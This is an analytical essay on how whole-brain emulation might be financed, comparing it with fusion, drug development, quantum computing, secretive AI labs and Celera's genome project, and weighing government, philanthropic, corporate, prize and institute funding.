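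Fusion companies also know they will have customers, because they would sell the same electricity as other producers. Google and the energy company Eni, which both invested in Commonwealth, have agreed to buy more than half the output of its first plant. Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes much of the recent enthusiasm for fusion to AI's demand for electricity. AI's growth therefore makes fusion more valuable, whereas AI would compete with emulations for the same work.

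Fusion companies can still run out of money for reasons unrelated to their results. In May 2025 the Canadian company General Fusion laid off about a quarter of its staff because it was short of cash, just after its new machine began its main experiments. The industry raised $2.64 billion in the year to July 2025, but World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* shows that companies had trouble finding investors.

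### New drugs

The trade association BIO studied drug trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that new drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trial to approval, when sales can begin. Only 7.9% of the drugs that entered human trials were approved.

| Point in development | Chance of passing the next step | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first human trials | 52% | 8% |
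| After the first trials, mainly of safety | 29% | 15% |
| After mid-sized trials of whether the drug works | 58% | 52% |
| After large trials | 91% | 91% |

Success in the middle step, the mid-sized trials, raises a drug's value the most. If a drug would be worth $1 billion once approved, a buyer who ignored delay and remaining costs could pay about $150 million for it before these trials and $520 million after they succeeded. The trials follow established rules, so buyers can check the results more easily.

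Moderna started in 2010 and had no product on the market until its Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020. AstraZeneca paid Moderna $240 million upfront in 2013, before Moderna had tested any drug in people, for the right to develop future ones. Moderna raised another $604 million in its 2018 public offering. Investors still fund drug research at a very early stage. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company set up by Alphabet, raised $600 million in March 2025 without having begun a human trial.

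Drug investors can also spread their risk. If an investor backs 20 drugs that each have an independent 7.9% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is about 81%. Backing 20 emulation companies would give much less protection, because most of them would depend on the unproven idea that researchers can work out what a mammal's neurons do from their structure and chemistry. If that idea is wrong, those companies would fail together.

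### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can be in combinations of 0 and 1. In theory it could solve some problems in chemistry and code-breaking that are impractical for ordinary computers, but today's qubits make too many errors for most of these uses.

Companies already earn some revenue by selling access to early quantum computers. Quantinuum had revenue of $30.9 million and a net loss of $192.6 million in 2025, and with its predecessors had spent about $2 billion on research over a decade, according to Barchart's *Dear Future Quantinuum Stock Investors, Mark Your Calendars for June 3*. In June 2026 the company raised $1.68 billion in a public offering at $60 a share. That price valued it at more than 450 times its 2025 revenue, according to Tech Times' *Quantinuum IPO Prices at $60 on Nasdaq Debut* (2026).

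Quantinuum's sales covered roughly 14% of its costs in 2025, a slightly larger share than Anthropic's sales covered in 2024. But Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold in 2025, while Quantinuum expects its revenue to grow by at most 10% in 2026, to $34 million. MarketBeat's *What Quantinuum (QNT) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that governments supply most of Quantinuum's revenue. Some customers are paying to prepare software for better machines they expect later, so the company's sales don't yet show that quantum computers are useful.

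PsiQuantum, which began in 2016, is closer to an all-or-nothing bet because it decided to go straight to building a large, error-corrected machine rather than sell access to small ones. In September 2025 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $7 billion. The chipmaker AMD also plans to invest, but neither company disclosed the sum (Popa, 2026, *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum*). Investors are still backing newer companies too. *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+* (Dotson, 2026) covers two rounds announced in October, and *Riverlane joins the quantum unicorn club with $140M in funding* (Wheatley, 2026) covers one announced in November.

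Few investors could judge a quantum computer's design themselves, but the US government has done some of the checking for them. DARPA, its defence research agency, runs a three-stage programme to find out whether any design could lead to a machine whose results are worth more than it costs. Its experts inspect each company's plans, data and components, and drop those that do not convince them. PsiQuantum says it is one of two companies in the final stage and that DARPA will pay it up to $125 million, depending on its performance. The Vanguard USA's *PsiQuantum gets $150M conditional Pentagon loan commitment* also reports $100 million from the Department of Commerce and a possible $150 million loan from the Pentagon.

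Investors can also track the error rate between stages. Quantinuum announced in October 2026 that its error-corrected qubits had made about five errors per million operations. The company plans to deliver a fully error-corrected machine in 2029.

### AI companies with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that SSI intended to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, AI that can outperform experts in nearly every field. The company had about 20 employees when investors valued it at $30 billion.

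Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion, citing *The Economist*, and attributes $5 billion of it to Nvidia. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. SSI is unusually secretive, but other new AI laboratories have also raised money before selling a product. *The Economist* counted 29 that had raised $23 billion between them in two years. Fewer than 35% of these had released a commercial product, so at least 19 had not.

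Most of SSI's investors had little to check except Sutskever's record, which includes some of the most important work in modern machine learning. When Nvidia invested in July 2026, SSI had not given a public demonstration in two years, but Nvidia had first received what Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) calls rare access to the company's secret research. Nvidia also makes the chips that SSI will use to increase its computing power tenfold, so its decision to invest is not purely a judgement about the research.

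SSI may not stick to its plan. In August the investor Gavin Baker said it would release its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). Even if SSI never sells an early model, its investors know that it could. Other companies already earn billions from AI far short of superintelligence, and they would pay a lot for SSI's staff. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025 and then hired one of its founders. An emulation company has few alternatives to the all-or-nothing payoff that SSI has chosen.

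Sutskever says SSI's research focuses on neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. So SSI, like Flourish, has raised money for ideas drawn from the brain, but not for brain emulation.

### The human genome

The race to sequence the human genome is the closest precedent for a private effort to make a connectome. Both projects assemble a very large map from millions of small pieces, and in both a company has to compete with public laboratories that give their maps away.

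Companies sold access to genetic data years before anyone had sequenced the whole human genome. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay $125 million for access to gene fragments found by Human Genome Sciences. Celera Genomics started in 1998 with a plan to read the entire genome in three years, well ahead of the public Human Genome Project. Its machines read millions of random DNA fragments, and its computers worked out how they overlapped. Celera and academic partners first tried the method on the fruit fly and showed that it worked on a large genome.

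Celera sold subscriptions to its database before the human sequence was ready. Amgen, Novartis, and Pharmacia & Upjohn signed up in 1999, and Pfizer soon followed. Large drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities paid much less. Subscribers got new human sequence as Celera produced it, software for finding genes, and sequence from other animals for comparison. They hoped to beat competitors to genes whose proteins drugs could target. Celera also filed preliminary patent applications on about 6,500 genes or parts of genes.

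The Human Genome Project published its new sequence data free every day. Celera could add this data to its own, which saved it a lot of work, but its customers could also use the free version. On 14 March 2000, President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair said that raw human genome data should be freely available to scientists, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day. The two projects announced their drafts of the genome together in June.

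After that, Celera mainly sold convenience, such as better software and more complete data, while the free version kept improving. Its revenue still rose, from about $43 million in the year to June 2000 to about $121 million two years later, but never covered the company's costs. In 2002 Celera turned to developing drugs. It closed the subscription business in 2005 and gave its sequence to the public database.

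A connectome would be harder to sell in parts than a genome. A tenth of the genome contains roughly a tenth of the genes, and a drug company can study one gene without having the rest, so n in the payoff curve v = wⁿ is about 1. A map of a random tenth of a brain's neurons would contain both ends of only about 1% of the connections, so n would be 2. A solid block of tissue does better because many connections are short, but the map still cuts off the longer ones at the edge. The drug companies also already knew how to use a gene, but none has yet designed a drug from a wiring diagram.

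### How an investor can profit before the project does

Investors can profit from a technology years before it earns anything, by selling their shares for more than they paid. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $30 billion within a year, so its first shareholders could have made several times their money, if they found buyers, without the company selling anything.

A profitable sale does not mean the project has created any value. In the five-stage example with a final prize of 490, an investor who pays 10 for the first stage has a 70% chance of selling the project for 19 two years later. After discounting, this chance is worth 10, the same as the investor paid. The buyer takes on the risk and the remaining eight years of waiting.

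Now suppose that the prize is zero, but everyone expects 490 until the work is finished. If every stage succeeds, the first four owners all sell at a profit and make 209 between them. The fifth pays 249 for the project and 10 for the last stage, and gets nothing back. Together the five investors lose 50, which is what the work cost.

Investors can reasonably fund a project with a plan to sell their stakes early if reaching a milestone changes its real chance of success, buyers can check that the company has reached it, and somebody will eventually want to own the finished technology. Cougar Biotechnology, for example, got private funding for its short trial of a prostate cancer drug. Johnson & Johnson bought Cougar for about $1 billion in 2009, while the trial was still running, and later sold more than $2 billion of the drug in a single year. Cougar's shareholders got their money before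 the drug earned anything, and Johnson & Johnson could profit from selling the drug without having to find another investor.

Johnson & Johnson would probably have paid the same price for the shares it bought even if it could never resell them. Someone who buys shares in a secretive company because the last round was cheaper might not, and then the early investors' profit depends on later buyers staying optimistic.

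Investors can lose their optimism quickly, even when the work is going well. Celera sold shares at $225 in March 2000, about two weeks before the statement by Clinton and Blair, and raised $944 million. It then produced the genome as promised. Quest Diagnostics bought the company in 2011 for $8 a share, less than 4% of that price. Free public data explains only part of the fall, because nearly all technology shares collapsed after March 2000. Quantinuum has met most of its technical targets since its public offering at $60, but finanzen.at's *Quantinuum* (2026) listed its shares at 28.82 in November. The site did not give the currency, but the shares had lost much of their value in either euros or dollars.

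An emulation company could attract money in either way. If it showed that a model predicts a living fish's brain activity, a buyer would have good reason to pay more for the company. A video like Eon's could raise its valuation too, if another investor believed the video mattered.

### What the funded projects have in common

| Project | Known demand | Patents or secrecy | Milestones outsiders accept | Public money | Early exits | Promised wait |
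|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | yes | partly | yes | yes | a few planned | 5 to 10 years |
| New drugs | yes | yes | yes | for the basic science | many | about 10 years |
| Quantum computers | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 to 7 years |
| SSI | yes | secrecy | no | none known | possible | no date |
| Celera | yes | for a few years | yes | mostly for its rival | yes | 3 years |
| Emulation | partly | weak | not yet | for brain maps | none known | about 20 years |

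SSI raised billions without milestones that outsiders could check, so investors do not insist on every condition in the table. The list also comes only from funded projects, so it can't show which conditions matter most.

Emulation scores moderately on known demand. Employers would buy human-level work from emulations if it were cheap enough, and some people would pay to survive as software. But nobody has signed a contract to buy either, whereas Google and Eni have signed contracts to buy fusion power.

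Brain emulation is poorly protected from competitors, because the best connectomes are free and it is unclear who would own an emulation's earnings. Governments also have good reason to keep such data free. The economist Heidi Williams found that scientists and companies did 20% to 30% less later work on genes that only Celera had sequenced than on comparable genes in the public data.

Emulation has no milestones that all its specialists accept, but the field could create some fairly cheaply. Independent testers could record a fish's brain activity, keep the recordings secret, and ask each team to predict them from the fish's connectome. This would do for emulation some of what DARPA's programme does for quantum computing. Investors would still have to judge how well success in fish predicts success in people. Drug companies can answer the equivalent question using records of thousands of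 earlier trials, but emulation has no such record.

Emulation has more public support than one might expect, because governments have already paid for brain maps that a company could use for free. But none of the public programmes would buy early emulations from a company, whereas governments do buy early quantum computers.

Early exits are the hardest condition for brain emulation to meet. None of the few emulation companies appears to have sold itself or gone public, so a first investor can't point to an earlier exit. An AI company might buy an emulation company for its staff or discoveries, but would probably drop the goal of emulation afterwards.

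The length of the promised wait may matter as much as any of these. Every company in the table that gave a date promised to finish within about ten years. Investors may well be disappointed, since fusion in particular has a long history of missed dates, but when they invested they could believe that the companies would finish fairly soon. Schons forecasts that a human emulation is still about 20 years away.

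### How much of the premise survives

Investors do fund projects that have nothing to sell until the end. Fusion companies have raised $14.24 billion, more than the $10 billion that *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives as a minimum for emulating a human brain. That money was split among dozens of competing companies, but Commonwealth's share was $4 billion, four times what Schons's mouse project would cost.

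Even so, investors seem to give much more to projects that earn money along the way. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one private round in May 2026, more than four times what all fusion companies had ever raised. The four largest technology companies spend as much as fusion's total in about a week. But investors may also favor AI because they think it will eventually be worth more than fusion.

These cases don't weaken the premises that machine learning pays its funders at each stage and that money makes a technology arrive sooner. Celera sold an unfinished map, but this gives little reason to doubt the premise that unfinished emulation earns almost nothing, because a connectome would be harder to sell in parts and free data ruined even Celera's business within a few years.

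## Who could pay for brain emulation

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected major companies to wait for solid demonstrations of the key technologies and a plausible path to profit before investing, but could not tell how far the field would have to advance first. They also warned that if investors waited until researchers had solved the fundamental problems, the money would only scale up small projects that already worked.

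Somebody else therefore has to pay for the demonstrations, and several of the roadmap's milestones are still missing.

| Milestone in the roadmap | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Realistic simulated body | exists for the fly |
| Simulation of a whole animal, using data on its species | rough versions for the worm and fly |
| Complete inventory of a nervous system, including how each cell responds | wiring only |
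| Proof that scans reveal what neurons do | none yet |
| Automatic process that turns brain tissue into a working model | partial, since people still correct the tracing |
| Emulation of a particular animal | none |

The best recent demonstration in a mammal is a model of the mouse cortex run on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that it has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model shows that computers can handle a simulation of this size. But its builders used databases of cell types and connections instead of one animal's connectome, so it simulates a typical mouse cortex.

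Brain emulation has no plausible path to profit yet. But outside funders would not have to pay for everything, because other industries already improve processors and simulations. The roadmap identifies work that has few other backers, including handling large numbers of tissue blocks, scanning at high volume and working out from images what neurons do.

### Governments

Governments can pay for this work without expecting revenue. The largest current example is BRAIN CONNECTS, the US programme for mapping mouse and human brains. NINDS, the neurological institute that helps run it, lists eleven grants. In fiscal year 2024, NIH gave $5.6 million to the Allen Institute's mouse centre, according to a grant record, and $3.3 million to Harvard's centre. At the Allen Institute's rate of funding, one centre would need about 18 years to spend the $100 million that Schons expects a mouse connectome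 to cost.

NIH planned the programme to last ten years, and NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invites applications until February 2027. But Congress sets the budget each year, and NIH divides the money among many laboratories.

Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, propose that Congress fund a single team by adding $30 million a year for five years to the National Science Foundation's budget. The team would spend $50 million on equipment and $100 million on running costs, and publish the connectomes of five small mammals chosen for their very different social behaviour: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat.

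Marblestone and Payne hope that the brain circuits behind social behaviour will help AI developers design safer systems. They argue that companies will not pay for the project, because no company could capture most of the value of an open map, and that university laboratories cannot keep dozens of engineers on one goal for five years. Both arguments are convincing, but Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research and Payne leads E11 Bio, whose methods the team would use, so they have an interest in the answer. The project would not record brain activity, so it would supply only one of the three things an emulation needs.

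### Philanthropists and focused research organisations

Astera, a non-profit institute founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, says that important work often gets no public or private funding if it is risky, slow or unpopular. Emulation is all three, and Astera has enough money to fund much of it. Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million to neuroscience over ten years. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised another $1 billion over ten years for AI based on principles from the brain. Together these come to $160 million a year, more than five times the working figure of $30 million for the whole emulation field.

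McCaleb does not mind waiting for a return, but he wants to build AGI. His researchers could stop studying a part of the brain once they understood its methods, as a company's researchers would.

Other donors prefer different goals. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for a "digital twin" of the human brain, which Stanford University announced in November 2026. Stanford did not disclose the sum. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will scan about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours and train an AI model on the results. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the activity of many neurons at once, so the model could not reproduce anybody's wiring. The Allen Institute started a $400 million programme in June 2026, but *Allen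 Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator* (Rice, 2026) lists its first targets as Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and similar diseases. Spread over its 14 years, that programme alone will receive about as much a year as emulation does.

Donors who want a connectome can pay a focused research organisation to make one. Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organization Portfolio* lists E11 Bio's supporters as Eric and Wendy Schmidt, James Fickel, the Hearst Foundations and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation. E11 doesn't need revenue because its job is to make brain mapping cheap and give the methods away. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) planned to map about ten times more tissue each year and reach a whole mouse brain within five years, which requires 100,000-fold growth.

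A focused research organisation typically has funding for five to seven years, which would suit a mouse connectome, but a human emulation would need three or four such organisations in succession. Each new organisation would have to find new donors when the previous one closed, and a donor might reasonably refuse to fund the first unless others seemed likely to fund the rest.

### AI companies

A large AI company could pay for emulation with profits from its other products. The $1 billion needed for a mouse emulation is about 12 hours of the combined capital expenditure that the four biggest technology companies planned for 2026. Google Research already has a connectomics group. The group helped produce the male fly connectome and made the tracing program that Schons credits with much of the recent fall in costs. Google has not published the group's budget.

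Shareholders tolerate such projects because they are small. A human emulation costing tens of billions would attract much more scrutiny, especially now that some of these companies are borrowing to build data centres. Managers would have to explain why the company should spend the money on copying a brain rather than on processors that customers were waiting to rent. They could justify brain research as a way to improve the company's AI, but that would not justify finishing the emulation.

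### People who want to be emulated

A rich person who hopes to survive as software might pay long before the technology works. Nectome, an American start-up, tested this market with a chemical method meant to preserve all the connections in a brain. The method kills the patient, so Nectome intended it for people who were dying. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that 25 people, including Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list, for a total of $250,000.

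Cryonics companies, which freeze people after death in the hope that somebody will revive them, have frozen fewer than 1,000 people since the 1960s, although a few thousand more have signed up. Alcor, in Arizona, charges about $80,000 to preserve a head. If 1,000 people paid that price, they would supply $80 million, and the companies would have to spend most of it on preserving them.

Much richer customers could pay more, and a thousand of them paying $1 million each could fund Schons's mouse project. But each would benefit almost as much if the other 999 paid, because the methods would work for everyone's brain. Customers who trust preservation also have little reason to hurry, and nobody would pay for the research if they all waited. One such customer could put $10 million in a trust, let it grow at 5% a year for 40 years, and leave about $70 million for his own scan and emulation.

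Some people may care less about financial returns. A 60-year-old billionaire who doubts that preservation works has a strong reason to want emulation within 25 years, and could pay for the early stages himself. But the first human emulation would probably be generic rather than a copy of a particular person, so the donor might not get what he wanted even if it arrived on time.

### Prizes and promises to buy

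The Brain Preservation Foundation, a small non-profit, has already offered a prize in a neighbouring field, for the first team to preserve a whole mammal's brain well enough to trace its connections. A team led by Robert McIntyre, a co-founder of Nectome, won the first part in 2016 with a rabbit's brain and the $80,000 main prize in 2018 with a pig's. The foundation checked the results with electron microscopes, so the winners did not have to persuade a customer or investor that the method worked.

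A prize pays only after success, however, so someone still has to fund the contestants. A single large prize for a human emulation would give those backers the same all-or-nothing payoff that deters them now. Smaller prizes for intermediate stages would help more. In the five-stage example, a payment of 15 after each of the first four stages cut the final prize that investors needed from 490 to 116. A sponsor who promised those four payments would pay at most 60, and about 27 on average, because many projects would fail before collecting them all.

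In an advance purchase commitment, a sponsor promises to pay an agreed price for a product that does not yet exist or is not yet available in quantity. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Drug companies already had suitable vaccines on sale or close to approval, so the promise mainly encouraged them to build factories. This example is weaker evidence that such a promise would persuade companies to begin 20 years of research.

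This method would suit connectomes better than emulations. A government could offer $30 million for each of the first five mouse connectomes that met a published standard of accuracy. Paying all five prizes would cost the same as Marblestone and Payne's proposal, but the government would owe nothing if everyone failed. Outsiders could check the maps by tracing a sample of neurons themselves. For an emulation, the sponsor would have to define success before specialists agree on how to measure it, and persuade companies that a government in the 2040s would still pay the prize.

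### A billion-dollar institute

*Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, published in The Transmitter, proposes combining several of these sources. David Markowitz, who wrote it and managed the MICrONS programme, wants a private institute that would employ hundreds of researchers, fund outside teams and start companies. It would begin with at least $1 billion, and he thinks income from the companies could make it self-sustaining within a decade. Its proposed goals include emulating cognition across a whole brain, recording whole brains and making detailed maps. Each area would need perhaps $100 million.

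Markowitz considers two alternatives, a new US government agency and an international organisation like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. He thinks both would face political obstacles, and that an international agreement would probably take decades. He also describes the present system as precarious. The fly connectome needed microscope images from Janelia, tools the intelligence agencies had funded through MICrONS, and analysis paid for by NIH, and nobody had planned for all three to be available together.

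His best evidence for the spin-offs is that MICrONS researchers started 12 companies, which raised $170 million. By the time he wrote, their owners had received $350 million from selling companies or shares. He says this dwarfed the government's investment, and it was three and a half times Schons's figure of $100 million for MICrONS. But founders and investors normally take most of the money from such sales, and the institute would have to fund itself from its own share.

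Suppose the institute employs 300 people at $150,000 each and spends $400 million over ten years on four large programmes. It would need $85 million a year. If the endowment earns 5%, about $560 million will remain after ten years and will yield $28 million a year. Spin-offs would then have to supply the other $57 million a year, about two-thirds of the budget.

If each programme did as well as MICrONS, the companies would raise $680 million and return $1.4 billion over a decade. After investors got their money back, $720 million would remain, or $72 million a year. The institute would have to keep nearly four-fifths of this, leaving the rest for founders, employees and the investors' profits. That share seems too much to expect from ordinary spin-offs.

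One very successful company could make up the difference. Investors valued Flourish at $2.5 billion in 2026. If the institute could sell a 10% stake in a company worth that much, the money would cover the shortfall for more than four years. Markowitz is also right that private money is moving into the field. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion in financing and commitments for 31 companies working on brain-computer interfaces and related devices.

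But the institute would then depend on its highest-earning products, which are unlikely to be emulations. Markowitz's example is mapping the circuits behind decision-making and using the findings to improve language models. An institute with a $57 million annual shortfall would find it hard to assign its best people to copying a mouse's memories. A donor who mainly wants emulation could prevent this by reserving part of the endowment for it, but that work would then have to rely on investment income.

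### If AI makes emulation cheap enough for one fund

The case for private investment would be stronger if a single fund could pay for the whole project. That would remove the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf described, because the project would not depend on later investors.

Brain maps have become cheaper fast enough to make this imaginable. In 2023, Wellcome estimated that a mouse connectome would cost more than $7 billion. Schons now estimates about $100 million. Marblestone and Payne think the cost could soon be nearer $30 million, and Payne mentions $10 million as a possible price for later brains, once somebody has paid for the equipment and development. The lowest prices also depend on software compressing the images as they arrive, because storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

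A large fund could already afford a mouse connectome at these prices, or Schons's $100 million insect emulation. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at $10 million per mouse brain, a human connectome would cost about $24 billion. The price would have to fall another 24-fold to fit within $1 billion. The fund would also have to pay for recordings and modelling, which have not become cheaper nearly as quickly.

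Falling costs also give investors a reason to wait. Let B be what a finished emulation is worth to an investor today, after allowing for delay and risk, and C the cost of the project if it starts now. If the cost halves in a year and investors discount at 15%, waiting is better whenever

(B − C/2) / 1.15 > B − C,

which is true unless B is more than about 4.3 times C. An investor who feared that a rival would finish first might still start at once. But the same cheap tools would make it easier for rivals to enter after the first company had done the hardest research, and their competition would reduce B.

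AI might also shorten the work. The LessWrong memo estimates that emulating a human after AGI arrived would take about six months if everything went extremely well, and more realistically over a year, with around $10 billion of equipment. Investors would hardly mind an all-or-nothing payoff after so short a wait, but by then AGI would be doing most of the work they had hoped to sell.

### If governments slowed AI

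A binding limit on AI development could restore some of that market. In the earlier example, one year of profit from emulated work was worth $3 billion to investors today, or $300 million if AI took over 90% of the work.

Suppose governments banned more capable AI before it could do this, and investors thought the ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The ban would then have about a 36% chance of lasting the 20 years until a human emulation was ready. If AI would take its 90% once the ban failed, the year's profit would be worth about $1.3 billion today, more than four times its value without a ban. With a 10% chance of collapse each year, it would be worth only about $630 million. An investor in emulation would therefore need to trust the ban to last much longer than politicians usually stay in office.

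The calculation also assumes that emulations could compete with existing AI models. A ban on more capable systems would leave today's models on sale, and they cost far less than $40,000 an hour, the memo's central estimate for an emulation. The price of emulation might fall, because companies that could no longer train larger models would have spare processors to rent out.

A ban could hurt emulation too. Regulators might restrict the AI programs that trace neurons, although they could easily exempt such narrow tools. They would have more reason to restrict research on how the brain learns, because it could lead to the AI they were trying to prevent. That would stop companies like Flourish, which are among the most likely private funders of brain maps. Investors leaving AI could also choose fusion or new drugs, where they would expect a return sooner than from emulation.

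### Whether early money matters

Donors may care less about profit than about having emulations sooner. An extra $100 million would bring emulations about a week sooner, according to the LessWrong memo, but this estimate comes from a simple table that assumes AGI arrives first.

| AGI arrives in | Emulation spending before then | Time the whole field saves | Share due to an extra $100 million | Time saved by that share |
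|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

The memo also estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months and that even $1 billion would save only half a month. It assumes that the slowest task after AGI will be finding the rules by which neurons respond and change, and that researchers can do little of this beforehand. Mouse scans and microscope manufacturing could proceed alongside that task, so finishing them early would not bring the emulation forward.

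The third column is guesswork, and everything else depends on it. If the field's early work saved ten times as much time, $100 million would save up to three months instead of about a week. But it could hardly save much more than a year if AGI could produce an emulation in about a year without help. The conclusion that early money saves little time is therefore fairly robust, provided that AGI comes soon and is as useful to neuroscience as the author expects.

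He then asks whether a week would matter. He thinks emulations could reduce the risks from AI only if governments had stopped AI development, and that an earlier emulation helps only if the ban would otherwise collapse just before it was ready. If the ban has a chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months, the chance that finishing Δ months earlier makes the difference is about

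h × Δ × e^(−hT).

This is largest when h = 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, it is about 0.9%. He also puts the chance that such a ban exists and emulations are useful at only 1%.

Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, has published a case for spending on it now, *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene 2024). Koene builds on an argument by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies have been increasing computing power very quickly, partly by spending far more each year, but cannot do this for long after a single cluster of processors costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress will slow and depend more on new ideas. Koene thinks those ideas may have to come from studying the brain, so emulation research is a hedge against AI stalling.

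Koene also argues that studying one region would not be enough. Different regions use different methods, for example to recognise objects or to store a memory after a single experience, and he thinks the brain's abilities depend on how these methods work together. He wants models built from detailed scans of particular brains, so that researchers can follow one thought from beginning to end and test what causes what.

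The memo's author and Koene disagree mainly about how likely AI is to stall. Suppose the chance is 20%, and an extra $100 million would bring emulation forward by one year if AI stalled and by 0.3 months if it did not. The possibility of a stall then adds 2.4 months to the expected speedup, and the possibility of no stall adds about 0.24 months. Most of the value of early spending could therefore come from the possibility of a stall, even if a stall is unlikely.

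Koene's argument is a stronger reason to study whole brains than to finish a human emulation. AI companies would gain most from his hedge, but they could stop funding the work once they had the ideas they needed. A donor who wanted the emulation itself would have to keep paying after that.
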